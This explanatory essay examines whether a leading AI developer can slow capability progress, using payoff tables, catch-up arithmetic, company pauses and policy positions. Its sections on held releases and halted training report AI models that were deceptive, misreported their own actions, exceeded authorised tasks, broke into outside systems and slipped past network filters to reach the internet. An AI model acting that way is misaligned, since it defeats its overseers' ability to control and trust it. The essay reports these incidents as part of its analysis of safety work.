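# Whether the leader of an AI race can slow down, and how its lead could be measured

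## What a lead in AI is, and why slowing down depends on it

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable AI systems, and in late 2026 two races overlap. A few American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, compete with one another. The United States also competes with China, where the main developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. The frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date.

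International Business Times Australia noted in *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (2026) that none of the four American companies has defined what winning would mean. A higher test score, a cheaper model that businesses use and a product integrated into a company's software are different kinds of success. The lead that matters for slowing down is the lead in capability, because people fear losing control of highly capable models and governments fear a rival having them.

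In 2026, slowing down is called pacing, which means slowing capability progress to a rate that safety work can match, without stopping it. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that this could mean capping the computing power that companies use for research while they go on selling existing models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for pacing in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend. He thinks the same proposal made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that researchers most need to study.

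### From pretraining to release

A new model starts with pretraining, in which it learns patterns from a very large body of data. This stage can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to an interview with Amodei summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The next stage is fine-tuning, in which, among other things, people score the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the answers that score well. The developer and outside auditors then test the model for safety problems. Since that interview, which dates from 2024, computing power has shifted from pretraining to the later stages of training. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power fell from 67% in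 early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while the share used for the later stages rose from about 5% to 55%.

Between the end of training and release, only the developer has the model, so the leader's public products show its past capabilities rather than its current ones. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, stronger than its newest public one, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of AI races, assumes that a company's internal capabilities become visible to others, and begin to earn money, only after a deployment lag.

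Developers also use their internal models to build more capable successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI saw "early signs" of it by June 2026, according to its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the research. But if models contribute more to building their successors, a project with better internal models will also do research faster, and a lead of a few months could widen by itself.

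A company can slow down at several of these stages. Anthropic chose two of them at the end of November 2026, as Teknófilo reported in *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. And for the first 14 days after it trains a model that is a new jump in capability, its researchers will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones, though they may use it for safety work once the company judges it safe for internal use. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much capability the company gives up this way, and a six-week delay may set its progress back by a different amount of time.

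### Why a leader hesitates

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

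Game theorists call this situation the prisoner's dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, illustrates it with numbers. A higher number means a better outcome for the country concerned.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Lower risk for both: 2.5 each | Follower takes control: leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
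| **Leader advances** | Leader takes control: leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | Contested and riskier race: 1.0 each |

The numbers come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless one of them advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

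The leader does better by advancing whatever the follower does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the follower pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the follower advances. The same is true for the follower, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would each get if both paused.

The strength of this trap depends on how dangerous each side believes a one-sided race to be. If the chance of catastrophe with a single racer rises from 20% to 35% and everything else stays the same, advancing alone yields only 2.45. Each country would then pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and only distrust would keep them racing. People who disagree about the risks of AI may therefore disagree about which game the rivals are playing, even when they set out the rivals' choices in the same table.

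The table also leaves out time. The leader's 0.6 is based on the assumption that the follower succeeds and takes all the control. The leader can avoid that outcome if its lead lasts long enough for it to slow down for a while and speed up again before the follower catches up.

### Three meanings of "months ahead"

Someone who calls a project six months ahead may have any of three quantities in mind, and Gan gives each its own definition.

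The capability gap is the difference in ability between two projects at one moment, measured in points on some scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That 18-point gap doesn't measure how many months apart the models are, and it would be a different number on another scale. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report called the American lead "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, as Business Today reported in *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The research group Epoch AI measures the lead in time and puts Chinese models about seven months behind on average, a figure that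 ChinaTalk uses in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Both findings can be right, because a few percent may take many months to gain when strong models bunch together near the top of a test.

The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. This is what people usually mean by "months ahead". It is a backward-looking measure that requires dates as well as scores, and the lag differs depending on whether models are dated by when they finished training or when they were released.

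Catch-up time is how long the leader could halt completely before the follower drew level. A leader considering slowing down needs to know this, but it has to be predicted, because the lag was measured under different conditions.

An invented example shows how these quantities can differ. Suppose the leader is at 100 points, the follower is at 88, and both gain 2 points a month. The capability gap is 12 points, and the calendar lag is six months, since the leader passed 88 six months ago. If the leader now halts, how long the follower takes to reach 100 depends on how fast it moves from then on.

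| The follower after the halt | Average speed | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Does all its own research and keeps its pace | 2 points a month | 6 months |
| Got much of its progress from the leader and now has less to copy | 1 point a month | 12 months |
| Gains new chips, or AI models that speed up its research | 3 points a month | 4 months |

The gap and the lag are the same in every row, and the longest catch-up time is three times the shortest.

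The second row depends on diffusion, the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's work, through publications, hired staff, copied outputs or theft. ChinaTalk compares it to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind uses less effort because the one in front blocks the wind, and loses that help when the front rider stops. After a halt, the follower can still learn from the leader's latest models, so its progress slows gradually. Gan derives a formula for catch-up time that takes this into account. Because a halt would reduce diffusion, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, though it puts the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months.

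Diffusion can also work against a leader that stops. A follower that steals the leader's trained parameters catches up immediately, however far behind it was. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined state, which is one reason some advocates of pacing want to use the time gained to improve security.

### Spending a lead

A leader can halt for safety work only until its catch-up time runs out. Slowing down also uses up the lead, but more gradually. In the first row of the example, a leader that drops to 1 point a month loses a point of its gap every month. After six months the gap is 6 points, and the leader could then halt for only three more months. A year at half speed uses up as much of the lead as a six-month halt. The leader also needs time to restart. If it takes two months to notice the follower's approach and get its research going again,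 it can use only four months of a six-month catch-up time.

All of this assumes that the leader knows which row it is in. If it plans on a lead of twelve months but has only four, the follower passes it in the fourth month and reaches 124 by the end of the year. The leader, which started 12 points ahead, is then 24 points behind. If it plans on four months but has twelve, it gives up eight months in which it could have worked on safety. A leader that fears the first mistake much more than the second will act as though its lead were short, or not slow down at all, so a long lead does nothing for safety if the leader doesn't know it has one.

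The size of a lead also depends on whether it is measured between companies or between countries. *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet Fraza, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are only a few months apart and that American models are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months, but about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. A company's lead can therefore be too small for it to slow down by itself, while its country's lead is still large enough to slow all its companies at once.

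People who want a larger lead before slowing down may not know how large it should be. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

### Three views

Parrack holds that the United States can slow down alone because it has about nine times China's computing power, which amounts to a lead of several years and matters more than its few months' lead in research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes the opposite view, that no leader can slow down. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, as Axios reported. The third view is that rivals can slow down only together. Its core argument is the two-by-two table, which shows that a side is exposed if it holds back alone, but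 both sides are better off if both hold back.

Many people in this debate hold parts of more than one view. The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States begin by itself, but expects this to gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but wants companies and governments to set the pace jointly. He also opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

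The choice between these views turns largely on questions of fact:

- How long is the calendar lag, going by the models that developers have released?
- How much do internal models change that figure, and can a rival or a government find out?
- How badly have governments misjudged such leads before, above all in the race for nuclear weapons?
- How much does a follower slow down once the leader stops, and so how long is the catch-up time?
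- Do rivals take fewer risks when they know the size of the gap, or more?
- If they agree to slow down together, can each side discover secret cheating while it still has time to respond?

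## The view that a leader can slow down alone

People who believe that a leader can slow down alone see its lead as time it can use for safety work. If the leader halts for less time than its rivals need to catch up, it is still ahead when it restarts.

Few people hold this view without conditions. Amodei would prefer a jointly set pace, but his second essay on pacing also defends going first. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to make choices that fitted its mission. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that the West could slow down without losing its dominance, because China is too far behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, though he thinks Anthropic's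 own precautions are woefully inadequate.

Alberto also thinks that other companies will struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI, though each of those two still has the other close behind.

How much of a lead is worth risking depends on who would take over. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley explains why Anthropic might reasonably refuse to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. A short delay may be better. If the extra safety work raised Anthropic's own chance to 85%, the delay would be worth it as long as the risk of losing the lead stayed below 20%, because 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. A leader that thought its rivals were equally careful could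 accept a much higher risk. A company that races because it expects to build AI more safely than others therefore has more to lose if it slows down and a rival overtakes it.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that projects in a close race have reason to skimp on safety, because any delay may let a rival win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should build a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could use some of that lead to get safety right. He thought a lead of two years would leave room for this but a lead of two months would not.

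*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, turns the idea into a story in one of its two endings. In the slowdown ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system is working against it, while its Chinese rival is only about two months behind. The company restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and confirms the problem. It then goes back to an older model and trains successors whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, the US government gives OpenBrain much of its American competitors' computing power, which adds to the company's lead while the slowdown reduces it. The AI Futures Project did not endorse many of the actions in this ending and cautioned that it rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

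In 2026 Anthropic wrote a form of the idea into the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic undertakes to delay development and deployment as needed while it has a lead, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty to slow down therefore ends if Anthropic loses its lead, and Anthropic has to judge for itself how long its lead is. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this version abandons Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable.

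### Whether rivals copy the leader

Amodei's other argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is that a leader influences its rivals. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and good practices attract good staff, which puts pressure on competitors. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

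He admits that the leader influences the other companies most, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company in second place can still have some of this influence. If so, a leader that slows down and loses first place keeps part of its influence, which makes slowing down less risky. But Calvin's list of complaints also includes an Anthropic remark that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believed this would be reluctant to use up its lead by slowing down.

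There is one good test of whether rivals do copy. On September 12, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks all four are good choices but finds that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

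Rivals give up more by copying a slowdown than by copying an evaluation scheme, and the evidence that they do so is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed training pauses in August and early September, but each had just had serious incidents of its own and may have paused independently of the other. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration. Mowshowitz objects to the argument itself, saying that a leader that races towards superintelligence to set an example on safety draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race on safety, and that the example isn't worth this if its safety standards are too low.

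### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic decided on its own to hold back the general release of its Claude Mythos model from February to June 2026. The model could reportedly find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing such flaws before attackers did. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold the model, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing it.

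According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's slowdowns, Amodei wrote on X in October that the hold had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The size of that lead is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* cites a calculation by the technologist Ramez Naam that put Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, and also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the comparison meant much.

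The Mythos hold was expensive for the company, but it is weak evidence that a company will give up capability. Holding back a finished model loses sales and gives competitors time to release something as good, but it does not weaken the developer's internal models, and researchers can still use the model to build its successor. It may even slow down followers, who cannot copy the model's outputs without access to it.

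At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to build into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's account did not identify them. Outsiders therefore had little information to check the decision against.

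OpenAI kept developing the Astra line and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, that its safety requirements slow its releases.

### Training that companies stopped

A halt in training comes closer to using up a capability lead. OpenAI's first halt followed an incident in July, when several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run then stayed on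 hold while smaller runs went ahead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays, and that extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Roon, a commentator many believe to be an OpenAI researcher. Roon welcomed the pauses but wanted companies to act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything.

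OpenAI's next halt was also a reaction. On September 20, an agent that should have had no internet access found a gap in the company's network filters and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically, and staff ended it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it confirmed the repair and tested its defences further, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports. The pause did not cover weaker models.

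Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it counted from the day of the incident. But KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, dates the decision to halt development to Friday, September 25, or just after. If the wider halt began then, it lasted about six days. Although OpenAI described this pause in unusual detail, outsiders cannot easily tell how much training stopped, or for how long.

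Outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's repairs either. In a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when the company announced in late October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

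Anthropic's delay from November to January is the clearest case of a leader slowing down by choice. Amodei writes that no incident prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of its model's parameters before it trained the next generation. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The same report cites METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. At that speed, losing six weeks of progress would be like losing twelve weeks a year earlier. Pretraining is only one source of progress, though, so the real loss is probably smaller.

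Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so the rise may partly reflect those purchases rather than investors' opinion of the delay.

Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment. A new frontier model may not help build its successor until the wait ends. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees the rule as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the rule would keep each one out of capability research for about 15% of its time as the newest model. Researchers could use the previous model during the wait.

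### Are these real slowdowns?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Tech Trenches says nobody else can audit the pause. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway.

The best reply comes from Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, five weeks before the essay. In it, Anthropic told investors it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. Another commenter expects that an employee would expose a fake pause. These are good reasons to think the delay happened, but they do not show how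 much capability Anthropic gave up.

The amount of progress lost may be small, because other research continued. Pretraining now takes up so little of the leading companies' computing power that a company can postpone it and still use most of its chips for other work, including making models more capable. A defender of pacing can answer that it never meant stopping all research, and that OpenAI used its smaller runs in August to test its safeguards. But researchers also learn from small runs how to improve the next large one, so the company may recover some of the lost progress when full training resumes.

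Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, ten days before the company's stock market debut. Tech Trenches concludes that the slowdown did not affect anything Anthropic was selling at the time. Pacing as Parrack describes it limits research and not sales, so this objection is weaker than it looks. But sales pay for more computing power, and each release gives followers something new to learn from.

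The hardest objection to answer is that the company decides when its slowdown ends. Anthropic will start pretraining when it is satisfied with its progress, and during the 14 days it decides what counts as safety work rather than capability work. Amodei writes that an evaluator could judge that distinction, but Tech Trenches finds no statement in the essay that anyone will check it or publish a record. Amodei himself says nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

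Outside evaluators could provide part of the answer. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. However, the team will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, not whether the company has kept to a schedule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

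Companies that slow down want this too, because they cannot see what their rivals are doing. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage.

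## The view that no leader can afford to slow down

OpenAI could recover from that disadvantage. People who believe that no leader can afford to slow down have in mind a loss from which the leader could not recover. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains a very large or lasting advantage.
2. The leader is only slightly ahead.
3. Nobody knows exactly how far ahead it is.
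4. Rivals will keep going if the leader slows down.
5. Any slowdown could therefore hand a rival that advantage, and the leader would lose everything it wanted to protect.

The conclusion also depends on whether losing to a rival is worse than losing control of the AI. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that comparison openly for military AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by the law professors Arbel and Tokson in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

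### Bessent and Trump

Treasury Secretary Bessent stated the first premise starkly on September 8, 2026, at the Washington event where he said the Chinese would not pause. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He thought America's large defence budget would not protect it in that case. Bloomberg thought the remarks were partly aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so he may have been making a political appeal more than a forecast.

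President Trump made the same case on September 13, the day after Amodei called for pacing. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports. He also said that winning would help deal with the technology's risks. He called the companies' concerns "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

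Neither man said in these remarks how long the American lead was, or how much of it a slowdown would use up. Bessent sounded less absolute in September, when he told a House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, taking both innovation and security into account, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The optimal rate could be lower than the maximum.

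### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes a more detailed case for staying ahead of China. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. If an American company then makes a leap as large as Mythos was in 2026, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by putting AI into its army and industry faster and by selling cheap models abroad.

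The United States still has the better models in the second scenario, yet Anthropic treats that scenario as a serious defeat. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that "whoever wins AI wins", because China gains the advantage there without reaching the frontier first.

Anthropic thinks policy decides which scenario comes true. In May it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It said Chinese companies were this close largely because they use American chips, which they smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres, and because they train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic wants the government to block both practices and to promote exports of American AI. It expects the advantage in computing power to then keep American companies ahead, since a company with more chips can run more experiments and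 find better methods. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how long a lead would be enough for pacing. Anthropic estimates that policy could achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months, which may be more or less than safety work needs. The company also has a commercial interest in the restrictions it recommends, because they would hold back competitors that sell similar models for less.

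Anthropic wants a long lead partly for safety. Like Bostrom, it expects companies in a close race to be less careful, and it adds that governments would hesitate to regulate them. By September Amodei was proposing to use some of the lead to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, but held that democracies could slow down by as much as their lead allowed. He therefore accepts most of the premises behind the view that no leader can slow down, but rejects that conclusion.

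### Countries and companies

The same argument has a commercial version, in which a company cannot slow down because its competitors might get ahead. Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?* presents the commercial and national versions together, but neither gives much support to the other. If Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI did not, Anthropic might lose customers and staff, while the American lead over China would stay about the same. A US government policy that slowed all American companies equally would shrink the national lead but could leave the companies' ranking unchanged.

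David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes Amodei's plan for common rules but does not object to a company slowing down by itself. The Straits Times reports that he supports a company's decision to be responsible if its unreleased models are frightening enough. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", he wrote. He added that companies also had selfish reasons for caution, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

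A company that loses first place can often regain it. Arbel and Tokson point out that the leading companies trade places on the leaderboards every month, and that customers switch between models based on cost and convenience. Falling behind still hurts a company, but it is not the permanent defeat that Bessent describes.

Companies have nevertheless used the national argument for commercial ends. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Some of the people closest to the race think mainly of their American rivals. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios.

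### Does the first to arrive win?

The strong form of the first premise is that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to get the outcomes one prefers in every area of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a lead in AI might become such an advantage. The leader uses its models to develop new weapons, including cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of retaliation, and beyond some point its lead becomes permanent. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of only months could be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human level to far above it in that time.

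*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that a country could be able to dominate rivals who have only today's AI, yet unable to dominate a rival whose AI is slightly worse than its own. The first two premises are therefore in tension. A shorter lead is less likely to be decisive, unless something makes the gap much wider within a few months.

In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the analyst Dan Wang writes that Chinese companies would probably follow soon after an American superintelligence. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, he argues, the United States could not keep a monopoly on it, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes him, answers that it mattered greatly who built the bomb first during the Second World War, and that being second or third mattered less in the Cold War. How much a lead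 in AI matters may similarly depend on whether the rivals are already fighting for survival.

The strongest reply from defenders of the first premise is that AI-assisted research could widen the gap fast enough, even if the follower stays exactly as many months behind. In the earlier example, the leader is at 100 points, the follower is at 88, and both gain 2 points a month. Suppose each developer's speed doubles once its models reach 100 points. The leader starts gaining 4 points a month immediately, while the follower needs six months to reach 100. By then the leader is at 124, so the capability gap has doubled from 12 points to 24, although the follower is still six months behind.

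Arbel and Tokson doubted in May that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They wrote that returns usually diminish as a technology develops, that AI companies would run short of hardware and electricity, and that rivals would soon catch up once their own models could improve themselves. Four months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. That makes a sudden jump more plausible than it was in May, but it does not show that the jump would last, or that the leader could turn it into power over its rivals before they made the same jump.

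Even some people who want the United States to stay ahead think there is no finish line. Anthropic calls the competition an ongoing contest for advantage and warns that the word "race" is misleading. Arbel and Tokson write that a country could win for good only by conquering its competitor, destroying the competitor's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They say the public should know if this is what politicians mean by winning.

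Bauschard asks what kind of lead matters. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as attack power grids or weapons through flaws the other side cannot detect. Leaderboards do not measure whether a model gives one side this ability.

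Defenders of the first premise can accept all of this and still worry that a few months could matter. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to find and exploit flaws in American infrastructure. Instead, the developers of the Firefox browser used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Those are good reasons to want to be first, but the benefit is limited, and a government could weigh it against the benefits of slowing down.

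### Nuclear weapons as a limit

A country with far better AI might still be unable to dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued this on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Luisa Rodriguez. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. As long as China has this capability, the United States cannot safely threaten anything that China would risk nuclear war to protect. Winter-Levy compares this with Russia. Its economy is about one-fifteenth the size of America's, but the United States still cannot coerce it on matters that Russia cares about enough.

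To remove this limit, the leader would have to find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build a near-perfect missile defence. Submarines make the first option especially hard because seawater blocks radar and the oceans are vast and noisy. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be fatal. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to narrow the search. But the defender can use decoys, jam signals and hide mobile launchers under netting, none of which requires equally good AI. The attacker also could not test the whole plan in advance, so a president would have to trust an AI system's conclusion that it had found every weapon.

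*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could weaken this protection. A successful first strike could begin and end a war within hours and leave the defender at the attacker's mercy. Winter-Levy partly agrees. He told Rodriguez that the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt. That state would see new missile defences or undersea sensors and have time to respond. It might not notice better software for analysing existing intelligence, so it could become vulnerable without knowing it. He still expects the attacker to be slowed by physical limits and by the time armed forces take to adopt new technology.

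Deterrence therefore makes total domination unlikely, though a sudden jump would weaken it. Deterrence does much less to stop a leader from gaining markets, stealing secrets or winning disputes that nobody would fight a nuclear war over. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of the race and finds that waiting offers none of the safety it offers in a nuclear standoff. But the model assumes that whoever first builds AI with general human-level ability completely dominates everyone else, which is the premise in dispute.

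### Uncertainty and speed

The second premise fits models better than computing power, where the American lead is much larger. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American company that lost its lead might therefore regain it, unless its rival had already gained an irreversible advantage.

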